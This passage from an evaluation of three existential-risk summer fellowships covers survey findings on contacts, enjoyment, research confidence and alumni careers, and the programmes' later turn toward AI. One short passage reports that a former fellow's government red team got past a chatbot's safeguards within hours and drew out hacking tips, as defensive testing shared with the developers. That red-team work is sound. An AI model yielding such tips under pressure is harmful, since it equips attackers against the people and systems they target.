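To measure these contacts, the joint survey asked fellows how many others in the programme they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, such as an introduction, advice on an application or comments on a draft. It also asked how many they expected to stay in touch with.

| Format | Mostly from | Could ask for a favour | Expected to stay in touch with |
|---|---|---|---|
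| Fully remote | SERI | 4 | 2 |
| Partly in person | CHERI, some SERI | About 10 | About 5 |
| Fully in person | CERI, some SERI | About 10 | About 5 |

Ten people is a large share of the smaller cohorts. CERI had 24 fellows and CHERI 21, so a typical fellow there may have felt able to ask nearly half of the others. A remote fellow at SERI, the largest programme, could ask about one in eight.

Fellows also rated how much they felt part of the same community, from "felt a complete outsider" to "felt like I had found my people". Those who attended partly or fully in person gave similarly high scores, while remote fellows gave clearly lower ones.

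On these measures, CHERI's short meetings worked. Its fellows made about as many contacts as fellows who lived together in a Cambridge college for ten weeks. Housing everyone for a whole summer is expensive, so a programme with a fixed budget might do better to admit more people and bring them together briefly.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks in the table. Nearly all of CERI's fellows were fully in person and nearly all of CHERI's were partly in person, so comparing the two formats largely means comparing Cambridge with Switzerland. CERI also ran two weeks longer, rejected a far larger share of applicants, and had fellows who started out more committed to the field. Perhaps full-time contact is better and CHERI made up for the difference in some other way, or perhaps the format does not matter much after the first week.

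Only SERI had fellows in all three formats, and those who answered were split almost equally among them. Comparing formats within SERI removes the differences between programmes but leaves fewer than a dozen people in each group. SERI also did not assign formats at random. Its visa rule kept international fellows remote, so remote fellows were more likely to be several time zones away from the others and to know nobody in California beforehand. Such fellows might have made fewer contacts in any format.

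It is unclear what "fully remote" meant at SERI. The programme counted about two thirds of its fellows as remote, but it also flew remote fellows to the Berkeley retreat described in the Laidlaw Scholars Network post. If the fellows who answered were split almost evenly between the three formats, about half of the remote group must have described themselves as partly in person, presumably because of the retreat.

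The other half may have been unable to travel. If so, the figures suggest that a few days together can more than double a fellow's useful contacts. But if they attended the retreat and still thought of themselves as remote, the retreat did much less. The survey doesn't show which is true, but a programme could test the effect by inviting a randomly chosen half of its remote fellows to a retreat.

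Oxford's 2020 fellowship shows that a remote programme can still create contacts, though it takes more effort. According to the *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*, one organiser set up about 80 introductions between fellows and researchers, mostly at FHI. The organisers also paired each fellow with another for a conversation every week. Asked how strongly they would recommend the fellowship to a friend, fellows gave an average of 8.89 out of 10.

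Those fellows scored each part of the programme from −1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable). The parts that arranged for two particular people to talk scored well, with mentoring at 1.73, the introductions at 1.67 and the weekly conversations at 1.44. A shared online office, meant to imitate working in the same room, scored 0.06, and the organisers thought it had hampered better attempts by the fellows themselves. The introductions took perhaps 100 hours of researchers' time. The organisers still thought meeting in person would have been better for networking and culture.

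No one seems to have asked SERI's remote fellows in 2022 how many introductions they received. Their four contacts may therefore reflect both the distance and how much SERI arranged for them.

### Enjoyment

Fellows rated their enjoyment at 8 to 9 out of 10 on average. CERI fellows' ratings averaged about one point higher than those in the other two programmes. Fully in-person fellows also gave higher ratings by a similar amount, especially compared with remote fellows, and L Rudolf L thought this might explain CERI's higher ratings. Ratings were slightly higher at the end of the summer than in the middle.

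Enjoyment was the only measure on which ten weeks in Cambridge clearly beat CHERI's short meetings. This matters if the aim is recruitment or retention, since happier fellows may tell friends to apply and may stay in the field longer. But organisers can also raise enjoyment with trips and good dinners that do nothing for research. ERA later listed low satisfaction as one way its fellowship could fail, but also warned against chasing better survey scores for their own sake.

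Women were a small minority in all three programmes. Those who answered the survey reported enjoying the summer as much as men did, feeling as much part of the group, and having as many people they could ask for career favours. With so few women, though, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed, and the survey could not reach women who had decided not to apply.

### Working in teams

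Only a few fellows worked in teams. Cambridge's list of presenters includes two pairs. CSER described the DNA screening project of one pair, Pálya and Delaney.

Many fellows who worked alone thought they would have done better and had more fun in a team. Many other solo fellows had mixed feelings or no preference, and a smaller number thought working alone was best. Nobody who had worked in a team thought they would have done better or had more fun alone.

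L Rudolf L concluded from this that it would be very worthwhile for more fellows to work in teams. That is reasonable to try, but few fellows worked in teams, and those who did had probably chosen each other or at least agreed to share a project. Their satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of how well two strangers would work together if an organiser paired them. Fellows who worked alone were also comparing their actual summer, including its frustrations, with an idealised collaboration.

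A better argument for pairs is that they might help remote fellows most. Someone working alone at home has no particular reason to talk to another fellow on a given day unless they share a draft. The survey did not test this, and its write-up does not give the number of remote fellows in teams.

### Lost hours and unfinished projects

Most fellows lost little time to organisational problems. The exceptions were one CERI fellow, who reported losing 200 hours, and three CHERI fellows, who reported losing between 30 and 100. All four seem to have enjoyed the summer otherwise, which is odd if the figures are right. But the CERI fellow also gave the programme 1 out of 10, the lowest possible score, for research skills gained, so the complaint should not be dismissed as a misunderstanding.

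L Rudolf L thought some people might have read the question as asking how much time they would have saved if everything had been perfect. By that standard, anyone could lose 30 hours in a summer. He could have avoided this doubt by asking for an example of each problem, since it is easy to tell an office that opens late from a fellow's own slow start.

He also tried to find out whether fellows were too optimistic about their projects. At the start, they estimated the probability that they would finish during the programme. Finishing meant meeting any success criteria they had set themselves, or producing work that felt complete and that they were happy with. At the end, they said whether they had finished, and he sorted their answers into "yes", "basically" and "no".

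The write-up shows the answers only in charts, without conclusions, so there is no figure for how many projects ended on time. If fellows had given an average probability of 80 per cent and only half had finished, they would have been overconfident. But the result would depend on whether projects in the middle category, which included work with substantial loose ends, counted as finished.

A fellow can also finish by narrowing the project. Someone who planned to review five policies but reviewed only two may be quite happy with the result, and Aldred, who gave feedback to fellows that summer, would have encouraged them to cut the other three. The 21 Cambridge fellows who presented at the symposium had not necessarily finished their papers, and Pálya and Delaney were still working on theirs in December.

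### They learned research but felt no readier for it

The survey's oddest result is that fellows' average comfort with undertaking a significant research project hardly changed, though research filled most of their time. They rated their comfort from 1 to 10 at the beginning and the end. A significant project meant one of at least a year, such as a PhD or a research post at a think tank, with a mentor available but with the fellow producing many of the ideas.

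Fellows also rated their comfort with entrepreneurial projects, such as founding a charity or running a large conference. This question served as a rough control because none of the programmes mainly trained people for such projects. Fellows started out less comfortable with them than with research, as one would expect of people chosen for research, but their comfort with entrepreneurial projects rose more in all three programmes. L Rudolf L suggested that young people may become a little more comfortable with everything as they gain experience.

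At the end of the programme, fellows rated how much it had developed their research skills, on a scale where 5 meant as much as an academic internship of the same length. The average was 5.7, which suggests that the fellowships taught about as much as an ordinary internship, or slightly more.

That would be a good result for such new programmes, but the scale makes it hard to interpret. The midpoint of a 1-to-10 scale is 5.5, so fellows who had no idea how to answer and chose something near the middle would have produced almost the same average. Many fellows were undergraduates who may never have had an academic internship, and so may have been comparing their summer with an imagined one. He wished he could separate the answers of fellows with research experience from those of fellows without it.

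A commenter noticed that fellows named learning to do research as one of the most valuable parts of the summer, yet did not feel any more comfortable doing it. The commenter wondered whether most of them had been comfortable from the start, since someone who begins at 9 out of 10 can learn a great deal and still rise by only one point. This would also explain why comfort with entrepreneurial projects rose more, as fellows had more room to improve there. Some fellows gave a similar explanation when asked whether they had become better at critical thinking, saying they had not, mostly because they were already good at it.

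The commenter wanted to see each fellow's comfort plotted against their improvement, but thought the survey's wording made this impossible. A rough version could use the rating out of 10 for skills gained, at least for the 25 fellows with linked answers. If fellows who started with low comfort became more comfortable and those who started high did not, the scale's upper limit would be a good explanation.

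That cannot be the whole explanation, because the individual answers show a few large drops in comfort alongside many small increases. If 20 fellows each gained half a point and five each lost two points, the average would not change, although four fifths of the group would feel more capable. On this reading, much of the puzzle comes from the averaging, and the few fellows whose confidence fell sharply are the ones worth asking about.

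L Rudolf L worried that these fellows had struggled until they were demotivated or burned out. But some may have learned something useful. A student who has enjoyed essays and assumes that a PhD will be more of the same can find out in ten weeks that it isn't, rather than after starting one. Whether a large drop is a failure or a successful test of fit depends on what the person did next.

He offered two other explanations in reply to the commenter. The first was that fellows improved but also discovered how hard research is. Beginners often overrate themselves because they know too little to see their mistakes, so a fellow might give herself 7 in June, become a better researcher, and give herself 7 again in September by a stricter standard. The second was that fellows did not improve much. They said they had because they wanted to believe it, and they either had a low opinion of academic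 internships or had never done one.

The second possibility is uncomfortable but cannot be ruled out. Fellows had given up a summer to learn research, and in 2023 at least 81 per cent of ERA's fellows listed research skills or subject knowledge among their top priorities before they arrived. People who came to gain these things would find it hard to conclude that they had not.

A more mundane possibility, which neither of them raised, is that "learning to do research" was one option on a list and could come near the top even if the gain was not large. A fellow might learn to search the literature and scope a question, rightly regard this as one of the best things about the summer, and still not feel ready to spend a year or more producing original ideas. The survey defined a significant project as something much more demanding than a summer project.

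ERA's 2023 results fit this fairly well. Its fellows rated their gain in research skills 7.1 out of 10 on average and their gain in knowledge 8.4, and many noted that ERA had offered little training in the specific methods their projects needed. The 7.1 can't be compared with the joint survey's 5.7, because ERA's scale was not tied to an academic internship. But the gap between the two ERA scores suggests that these programmes were better at teaching fellows about existential risk than how to study it.

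L Rudolf L and the commenter agreed that the way to decide was to measure skill without relying on fellows' own ratings, and that asking mentors would be the easiest first step. Mentors are better judges than fellows, but they may be biased too. Those who had supplied part of the project idea would partly be judging their own work, CERI paid its mentors, and few people like to report that a student they advised all summer learned nothing.

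A better test would have each fellow write a one-page research proposal in the first week and another, on a new question, in the last. Experts would mark all the proposals without knowing which came first. If the marks rose while fellows' comfort stayed flat, they had improved without noticing. Asking them at the end how good they had really been when they started would show whether they had begun to judge themselves more strictly. If the marks did not rise either, wishful thinking would be the likelier explanation for the high value fellows put on learning research.

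Even then, rising marks would not prove that the fellowship had caused the improvement, since students also improve over a summer spent elsewhere. To test that, the organisers would need the same two proposals from applicants they had narrowly rejected. CERI turned away more than 600 applications in 2022, so finding such people would have been easy, but the organisers would probably have had to pay them to write two proposals for a programme that had just rejected them.

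## Did the fellowships lead people into alignment careers?

Some former fellows now work on risks from AI, including one who leads a British government team that attacks new models to find their weaknesses. Nobody has shown how many former fellows do this work, or whether the fellowships led them to it.

The weakest version of the claim is that some former fellows work on alignment today. Counting them would require a complete list of fellows, each fellow's current job, and a consistent rule for what counts as alignment work. None of the three programmes seems to have published a complete list of its fellows.

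A stronger claim is that the summer helped fellows enter alignment careers. The evidence would be particular events, such as a paper written with a mentor, a reference that persuaded an employer, or an introduction that led to a job offer. Fellows can describe these events, but they are likely to overstate the programme's role because it paid them and they enjoyed it.

The strongest claim is that fellows who now work on alignment would not be doing so without the fellowship. Fellows' own accounts are not enough to show this, because fellows can only guess what they would otherwise have done. Testing the claim requires comparing fellows with similar people who did not get a place, ideally applicants who narrowly missed one.

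One programme would have been too small for this test. If 40 per cent of fellows and 20 per cent of the near misses ended up in alignment, groups of 24, as at CERI, would give about ten against five, which could easily be due to chance. Groups of 73, roughly the total for all three programmes in 2022, would give about 29 against 15, which would be hard to attribute to chance. The programmes could have run this comparison together, as they did their joint survey, but there is no sign that they did.

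### Committed before they arrived

In the joint survey, taken at the start and end of summer 2022, fellows estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years of their lives in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average estimate was about 0.8 at the start and did not rise by the end.

The survey's compiler suggested that fellows' answers had little room to rise. Someone who starts at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 can gain at most 0.2 but can lose 0.8, so a few large drops could cancel out many small gains. This may have happened with fellows' comfort with research.

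This ceiling effect explains why there was no large rise. But the fellows' estimate did not rise at all, though it could have gone from 0.8 to 0.9, which would have halved their estimated chance of not staying in the field.

Timing is a better reason not to read the flat average as a failure. Fellows first answered the question after they had won a place, so they could already include the fellowship's expected benefits in their forecast. A student who would have said 0.6 if every programme had rejected her might say 0.8 after CERI accepts her in April, because she expects a mentor, a project and new contacts to help her. If the summer goes as well as she hoped, she will still say 0.8 in September. The fellowship will have added 0.2 to her chances, but the survey will show no change.

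If fellows are good at forecasting, their estimates should not rise on average, whatever the fellowship does for them. If they could predict that the summer would make them more committed, they should have given the higher number in June. The flat average is therefore weak evidence of what the fellowships caused, though it does suggest that fellows did not leave more committed than they had expected to be.

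The question also leaves out what employers look at. A fellow who is as determined in September as she was in June may still have a better chance of getting a job, because she now has a piece of written research, a mentor who can vouch for it, and ten people she could ask for a favour.

Fellows may have been too confident in their forecasts, since five years is a long way ahead for an undergraduate to predict. ERA, which ran the Cambridge programme after 2022, expected only some of its fellows to make research on existential risk their main focus. It listed fellows turning away from the field altogether as a risk, though it had so far seen no evidence of this. Nobody appears to have compared the 2022 fellows' forecasts with their later jobs.

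CHERI's fellows started about one standard deviation below those at SERI and CERI, a large gap, and their answers changed more over the summer. Four of them became much less likely to expect a career in the field, though the survey's largest increase also came from a CHERI fellow. Each programme had perhaps eight linked answers, so those four could be half of CHERI's group.

That is what one would expect, because CHERI deliberately chose some newcomers. Their forecasts are less settled, so a summer of research can move them a long way in either direction. CHERI therefore had the best chance of changing people's careers, but also the clearest evidence of putting some people off.

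### What they planned to do next

The first questionnaire asked fellows which careers they were considering. The compiler sorted their answers into categories, and the most common were research posts, technical AI alignment and community-building. Many of those considering research planned to do a PhD, and many had not yet chosen a subject. SERI's fellows were less likely to mention research in general and more likely to name something specific.

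Alignment ranks surprisingly high, given that few of the fellows may have been working on it. In Cambridge, only three of the 21 fellows at the closing symposium had done technical AI research. SERI and CHERI may have had more, but some of the people considering alignment probably spent the summer on pandemics, nuclear weapons or AI governance.

Fellows could say they were considering a career without committing to it. The organisers also asked about career plans only once, at the start, and the compiler later thought they should have asked again. The answers therefore show that alignment was already popular with the people the programmes admitted, but not whether a summer among people worried about AI made it more popular.

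The question about five years of work can't fill this gap, because it covered every kind of existential risk. A biology student who decided in August to move into AI could have answered 0.8 both times. The survey would then show no change, although her case is one of the most interesting for judging whether the fellowships led people into alignment.

### What they would have done without a place

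In the first questionnaire, fellows also said what they would have done that summer if they had not been accepted. The most common answers were an internship unrelated to existential risk or effective altruism, independent research or study, activities unrelated to a career (such as holidays, rest and hobbies), and a job within effective altruism that did not concern existential risk. Other answers included continuing existing research and joining another existential-risk initiative.

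For many fellows, then, the programme replaced a summer that would have had little to do with existential risk. This is the best evidence in the survey that the fellowships changed anything, but it only covers one summer. A student who would have spent July at a software company could still have applied for a job in AI safety after graduating, and most fellows already believed at the start that they would end up in the field (their average estimate was 0.8).

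The people who would have done research alone are harder to judge. Most would have had no organisation behind them, and few would have had a mentor. But several mentioned grants from FTX's regrantors, people whom the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had authorised to give away its money. They might have been paid to do similar research, and the fellowship mainly added supervision and company. (FTX collapsed that November, so it was lucky for them that they did not depend on it for longer.)

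The answers probably exaggerate how little fellows would have done with their summers otherwise. CERI had promised to notify successful applicants by the end of April, and its programme began in July. A student accepted in April could stop looking for anything else, so she might truthfully have said in the survey that she had no other plan. If CERI had turned her down, she would have had two months to find one. Asking applicants for their second choice before telling them the result would have avoided this problem.

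### Where seven AI fellows went

Aldred's record of the 2022 Cambridge symposium is the best list for tracing fellows' later careers. It includes seven who worked on AI, counting Jim Buhler.

| Fellow, CERI 2022 | Type of project | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Davies | Technical | UK AI Security Institute |
| Pranav Gade | Technical | Conjecture |
| Tim Farrelly | Technical | Not traced |
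| Catherine Brewer | Governance | Coefficient Giving |
| Somsubhro Bagchi | Governance | Not traced |
| Yilin Huang | Governance | Not traced |
| Jim Buhler | Miscellaneous, on AI | Not traced |

This report does not trace the careers of four of the seven. Any of them may be working on AI, and their omission is not evidence that they have left the field.

All three known posts appear in *Alumni outcomes*, an undated page where ERA, CERI's successor, names alumni who work on reducing risks from advanced AI. The page is partly out of date, since it puts Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, at Microsoft in one place and at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, in another. So Gade and Brewer may have changed jobs since ERA listed them.

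Other sources confirm Davies's post. The Malaysian newspaper The Star interviewed him for *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). He leads a red team, a group that simulates attacks on AI systems to find their weaknesses. His team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team shares such results with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

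Davies was also on the institute's founding team and set up the group he leads there, according to the *Xander Davies* page of OATML, the Oxford research group where he began a PhD in 2024. The position is senior for someone who was about 21 during his summer at Cambridge.

Davies's work is certainly AI safety, but it is alignment only in a broad sense. A model trained to refuse requests for hacking tips is not doing what the company wants if it provides them after six hours of pressure. However, the danger that Davies's team studies comes mostly from the person asking, not from any aims the model might have.

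Gade's employer, Conjecture, is a better fit because it is a London company founded to work on alignment, though ERA does not say what Gade does there. Brewer works at Coefficient Giving, which funded the Cambridge fellowship when it was called Open Philanthropy. A grantmaker can have a large influence on alignment research without doing any. Of the seven, one works in AI safety according to recent, independent accounts, one probably works at an alignment company, and one works for a funder.

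Two of Cambridge's biology fellows are also on ERA's list. Oscar Delaney, who studied DNA synthesis screening, is at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Hamza Chaudhry, who studied how countries govern outbreaks, is at the Future of Life Institute. Both work in policy, not technical research, and have at least partly moved from one risk to another, which is the kind of change the survey could not detect.

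Some fellows went on to work for the fellowship itself. According to ERA, Delaney returned in 2023 as research manager for biosecurity, Gideon Futerman, a climate fellow in 2022, managed the climate research, and Hanna Pálya was community manager. These three were among the 21 people who had presented their work at the previous year's symposium. The jobs gave them experience, and community-building was one of the careers that fellows said they were considering. But the jobs would not have existed without the programme, so they are not evidence that other employers valued it.

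### Stanford and Switzerland

Alumni of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) are much harder to follow, because its list of featured projects from 2021 does not name the students who did them. One student, Bergerson, can be identified from her public review of inverse reinforcement learning. It lists SERI as her affiliation but gives a New York University email address, so she was probably among the first students SERI accepted from other universities. She still had ties to the programme a year later, when she helped with the joint survey. No record of her current job was found.

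No CHERI fellow from 2021 or 2022 has been traced. Pivotal Research's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* advertises a cohort of CHERI's successor programme starting after November 2025. It mentions alumni at GovAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and the research group Timaeus, and others who founded AI safety organisations, but it gives no names or years. By then the programme had run for several summers and had come to focus much more on AI, so all of these alumni could have taken part after 2022.

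The three programmes probably had between 140 and 160 fellows in total from 2020 to 2022, though this estimate relies on planned places and guesses for the first two summers. Five of these fellows are known to have a post at an organisation that works on AI or funds such work. All five were in the 2022 Cambridge programme, where they made up about a quarter of the presenters.

Five out of 150 is not a success rate, because most of the others have not been looked up. An organisation with everyone's email address could find out far more in a few days. It would need to ask both those who had left and those who had stayed, and report how many did not reply.

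### Why a list of successes misleads

ERA has supported more than 200 fellows and names 27 of them, or at most 13 per cent, in its list of alumni working on AI. It describes these as "some" of its alumni, so the true share working on AI is probably higher, but the page doesn't show how many of the other 173 or more fellows do so.

Fellows who stay in the field are also easier to find. Davies has a page at his university, another with a training programme for AI safety researchers, and a newspaper interview. A fellow who became a schoolteacher is unlikely to have any of these, or to appear on a page meant to attract applicants. Searching the web therefore overrepresents fellows who stayed, much as the programme's advertising does.

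A list of employers also may not show which alumni have jobs that some supporters would regard as a bad outcome. Some effective altruists worry that fellowships may supply the companies building the most powerful AI systems with staff who make those systems more capable. A rough count of more than 600 alumni of nine AI safety fellowships, including ERA and Pivotal, put about 4.5 per cent at such companies outside the safety teams. The person who made the count warned that it relied on quick judgements and AI tools, and it mostly covers people who took part after 2022.

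### What the programme's own stories say

ERA published profiles of six alumni after the 2023 fellowship. It chose the alumni itself and said they were not a representative sample or proof of its impact. ERA had planned to publish an impact evaluation in the same series, but in the profiles it mentions only a separate in-house evaluation that it "might" publish.

Only two of the six had been fellows in 2022. One was Brewer, who had just finished the first year of a degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. The next summer Brewer studied cases of rapid regulatory change in the United States as a research fellow at GovAI, then joined MLAB, a machine-learning course for people interested in alignment. By then Brewer was also running the governance team of a student AI safety group. Brewer took these steps in quick succession before getting a job at a major funder.

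Brewer gives most of the credit to the other fellows, and describes learning as much from conversations and informal reading groups as from the official programme. This supports the claim that the summer helped, but Brewer doesn't suggest that they would have done something else without it. They were already interested in this area, having applied for an existential-risk fellowship after one year at Oxford.

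The other 2022 fellow was Sarah Weiler, who wrote an overview of nuclear risk. She had been studying international relations in Denmark and heard about CERI from one of its cause-area leads. When ERA wrote her profile, she was a data scientist at the European Commission's research centre, working on early warning of conflicts outside the EU. This work is close to her fellowship subject but is not a job in existential risk as CERI defined it.

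Weiler made a more specific claim about what the fellowship caused. After she finished her work in Cambridge, staff at CSER and at ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, contacted her about a joint project on nuclear risk. She thought this would have been very unlikely without the fellowship. Her claim is easy to believe, because they would not have known about work she had not done, but it is about one project rather than her career.

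The strongest testimony comes from Iyngkarran Kumar, a 2023 fellow who studied how advanced AI might carry out cyberattacks. He thought it highly likely that he would not have had his next job without the fellowship, and credited the contacts he made. Yet he had already spent much of his second and third years at university learning about existential risk from AI. He had taken a course on AI safety, organised a reading group and written his dissertation on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

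Both parts of Kumar's story can be true, because without the fellowship he might have missed that job and taken another one in AI safety a few months later. Fellows can reliably report how they got a job, but they are much less reliable on whether they would have found a similar one without the fellowship.

Charlie Harrison, a 2023 fellow who researched protests against AI, was unsure whether he would stay in the field, but said that working on existential risk now seemed "a much more viable route". A programme trying only to impress would have left that out. His account is also more believable than one in which eight weeks settle someone's career.

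### Cause or selection?

The sceptical view is that the programmes picked people who were already heading for alignment careers. CERI judged applicants partly on their motivation and admitted 4 per cent of them. *Announcing ERA* describes its fellows as people "dedicated to using their summers (and in many cases, their careers)" to address large threats. If that was true when they applied, the fellowship deserves little credit for their later careers.

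Davies fits this view well. According to *Xander Davies*, his profile with the training programme MATS, he founded and led the Harvard AI Safety Team, a student group. The profile gives no date, so he may have founded the group before or after his summer in Cambridge. Either way, a computer science student at Harvard who wanted to work on AI safety had other ways in. According to The Star, he turned down a technology job in San Francisco for the institute, which probably took strong convictions of his own.

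There is a little direct evidence about rejected applicants. A former fellow who later managed ERA's climate research knew of a few who had gone on to AI safety jobs much like those fellows took. Rejection therefore did not rule out a career in the field, but nobody has counted these cases, and people are more likely to notice rejected applicants who succeed than those who give up.

The favourable view is that even motivated students need a way to begin. Employers want evidence that someone can do research, which is hard to produce without a supervisor, money and time. Davies's summer project very probably led to the paper on grokking and double descent that he published the following March. Doctoral programmes look for papers like that, though it is impossible to tell how much this one mattered to Oxford or to the British government.

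Another fellow, from ERA's 2023 cohort, wrote that the programme had "significantly fast-tracked" their move into AI governance by giving them the time and legitimacy to approach experts. This modest claim is probably the most plausible one for students who were already committed. The fellowship did not change their career plans, but it may have helped them enter the field a year or two sooner.

The count of alumni from nine fellowships offers some support. Of the 84 ERA alumni, 17 did another fellowship afterwards and only eight had done one before. At MATS, which is more advanced, 15 of 218 did another afterwards and 33 had done one before. ERA therefore seems to be an early step. Thirteen people had done both ERA and GovAI's fellowship, as Brewer did. But for some people a fellowship led only to more training, and the person who did the count thought it inefficient for so many to need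 a second one.

In 2024 ERA decided to take only AI projects, citing the success of its AI alumni as one reason. It pointed out that four of the six published profiles were of people in AI. A former research manager for AI governance answered that there were other reasons for this success. The AI fellows had on average been more senior than the others, and some had several years of work experience. There had also been more of them, and far more jobs had opened in AI than in nuclear or climate work.

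The former climate manager added that 75 per cent of the 2022 fellows in one non-AI subject now had jobs or PhD offers related to existential risk from AI, and that this seemed similar to the rate for that year's AI fellows. Cambridge's groups were so small that 75 per cent most likely means three people out of four. The figure is one person's recollection, but it suggests that most of that year's AI fellows stayed in the field, including some not traced here.

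Fellows who spent the summer on something other than AI did about as well, which weakens the case that a fellow's AI project caused the later AI career. They may have switched to AI because of what they heard from other fellows, which would be an effect of the fellowship, or because that was where the jobs were. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, two months after the Cambridge programme ended, and the British institute that employs Davies did not exist until a year later. Many able graduates with no connection to existential risk also moved into AI in those years.

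The same former manager thought the programme was more likely to have changed the fellows from other subjects, because they arrived with less background in existential risk. Nederlof admitted newcomers at CHERI for the same reason. Results for such people would vary more, and on balance the manager still slightly favoured concentrating on AI.

Even when a fellow got a job only because of the fellowship, the field may have gained little. If an AI safety organisation had 100 applicants and hired a former fellow, it would otherwise have hired somebody else, who might have been nearly as good. The field gains only the difference between the two hires. The gain is larger where employers struggle to find anyone suitable, or where a fellow starts something that would not otherwise have existed, as Davies did with his red team.

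The value of the fellowships depends heavily on how much they raised fellows' chances of a career in the field, which nobody has measured. If the 2022 Cambridge programme raised the chance for each of its 24 fellows by ten percentage points, it would have produced 2.4 additional careers, at a cost of about $212,000 each if Open Philanthropy's $509,543 grant was the whole budget. An increase of only two points would have produced about half a career, at a cost of over $1 million per additional career. The fellows' survey responses and ERA's list are consistent with either increase.

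## What did the programmes become after 2022?

The Cambridge and Swiss fellowships continued under new names and moved towards AI. The Stanford fellowship went back to admitting only Stanford students and still covers several risks. SERI MATS, a separate alignment programme that began inside SERI, had 60 participants by the summer of 2023, more than any of the three fellowships had in 2022.

| Programme | Year | Fellows | Length | Place | Subjects |
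|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERI | 2022 | 24 | 10 weeks | Cambridge | Several risks |
| ERA (formerly CERI) | 2026 | 24 | 10 weeks | Cambridge | AI |
| CHERI | 2022 | 21 | 8 weeks | Mostly remote | Several risks |
| Pivotal Research (formerly CHERI) | 2024 | No figure found | 9 weeks | London | Mainly AI and biotechnology |
| SERI | 2022 | 28 or 33 | 10 weeks | Berkeley and remote | Several risks |
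| SERI | 2026 | No figure found | 10 weeks | Stanford | Several risks |

### Cambridge in 2023

The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) was originally the fellowship side of CERI. It opened applications in March 2023 for its first summer under the new name. Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor, providing a legal home and handling much of its administration. ERA raised weekly pay from £560 to £600 but shortened the fellowship from ten weeks to eight, so each fellow earned less in total.

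ERA still covered subjects other than AI. It received 167 applications for AI governance, 127 for technical AI safety, 100 for climate change, 96 for biology, 86 for a miscellaneous category and 51 for nuclear weapons. AI was the largest subject, but more than half of the applications were for the others.

ERA had planned for about 20 fellows but took 31, because it liked so many of the applicants. It made room by letting some take part remotely. Thirteen of the 31 (42 per cent) were women, compared with 30 per cent of the Cambridge fellows who answered the 2022 survey.

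### What ERA learned

ERA asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on its form, but the 17 fellows who later reported their time had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20. CERI had estimated two hours for its own form in 2022, so its 650 applications probably also took much longer than it expected. Successful applicants may have spent longer on the form than most, but an accurate estimate would still have helped people decide how many programmes to apply to.

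ERA considered asking applicants what they would do that summer if it rejected them, but decided not to because applicants would have had a reason to make their alternatives sound worse. It also wondered whether it would have more effect by favouring people without good alternatives. ERA could have collected the answers on a separate form that the markers never saw. This would not have helped it choose fellows, but it would have provided evidence of what the fellowship changed.

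ERA interviewed 80 people for about half an hour each, asking everyone in a subject the same questions. The interviews changed the ranking considerably, which ERA took as a reason to keep them. A commenter, Joseph Lemien, warned that comparing the form with the interview this way was misleading. ERA had interviewed only people with high marks on the form, and when everyone in a group has similar marks, those marks predict little about how they will do in the interview. The form and the interview might have agreed much better across all 631 applications.

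ERA kept the 2022 arrangement of a subject mentor and a project manager, but spelled out the manager's job. Managers met each fellow for about an hour a week and spent another half hour preparing. The manager and fellow agreed on goals for the following week, partly because fellows underestimated how long things would take. In one example, a fellow planned to use code that turned out not to exist.

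Fellows also had to submit an abstract by the end of the first week, including a theory of change, an explanation of how the project would reduce risk. This dealt with a problem Aldred kept running into in 2022, that fellows could not say who would use their research. The managers found that a written theory of change also helped when a project changed direction, because the fellow could see which assumption had failed.

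Some fellows thought the managers were too junior, but ERA doubted that more senior people would have wanted the job. Others wanted joint meetings with their mentor and manager, or a clearer idea beforehand of what ERA expected and when. ERA acknowledged that it had no standard way of approaching possible mentors.

ERA held 34 speaker events in eight weeks, far more than it could organise well. At one of them, Paul Edwards, SERI's co-founder, discussed whether climate change is ungovernable. Fellows rated the events 7.7 out of 10 on average, and most complaints were about short notice. One fellow gave the events 9 for quality and 2 for organisation.

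ERA tried to teach research methods but judged the attempt "rather unsuccessful", because a fellow working on the mathematics of AI agents needs different skills from one studying treaties. Concentrating on one subject would make methods easier to teach, though ERA did not give this as a reason for its next decision.

### Only AI

In early 2024 ERA renamed its programme the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship and stopped taking projects on risks other than AI. The change became public between 26 December 2023, when the EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance* entry still described a general focus on existential risk, and 5 April 2024, when applications for the new programme closed. ERA suggested that people who wanted to work on other risks apply to the University of Chicago.

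ERA said it wanted to direct its resources towards AI, which it called "an increasingly capable emerging technology". Moritz von Knebel, who had managed its AI governance research, pointed out that this had also been true of AI in 2023 and asked what had changed. ERA replied that its alumni in AI had done well and that Cambridge was a good place to find mentors. ERA had partnered with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the AI safety laboratory of David Krueger, who had co-written the paper on grokking with Davies and Langosco. Its office also housed a local AI safety group.

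Von Knebel answered that most of this had been in Cambridge for years. He said that, by the same reasoning, having CSER nearby would be an argument for covering more risks. Gideon Futerman, the former climate manager, thought that London might have more people in AI governance, and that collaboration between subjects set Cambridge apart. Being in Cambridge had allowed him and his colleagues to arrange events that were mostly not about AI, yet people from every subject attended them.

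ERA's review of 2023 supports Futerman on this point. ERA reported that fellows from different subjects often talked to one another and that almost every event drew a mixture of subjects. It thought this variety was one reason fellows felt free to disagree. A programme devoted to AI can still bring together lawyers and programmers, but it is less likely to include someone who thinks AI is not the main problem.

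Futerman was more convinced by the argument that junior people could get jobs much more easily in AI safety than in some of the other fields. This also explains the timing better than Cambridge's institutions do, because CHERI, which had no comparable AI laboratories nearby, moved in the same direction that year.

Money may also have influenced the change. Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* records a grant of £1,876,458 for two AI fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance, almost three times its grant for the 2023 programme. The two grants covered different amounts of work, and no source found shows that Open Philanthropy asked for the change. ERA had, however, chosen a subject that its main funder was willing to support with a large grant.

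In 2023 ERA described its mission as reducing the probability of "an existential catastrophe". By 2025 it had changed this to "catastrophic outcomes caused by AI".

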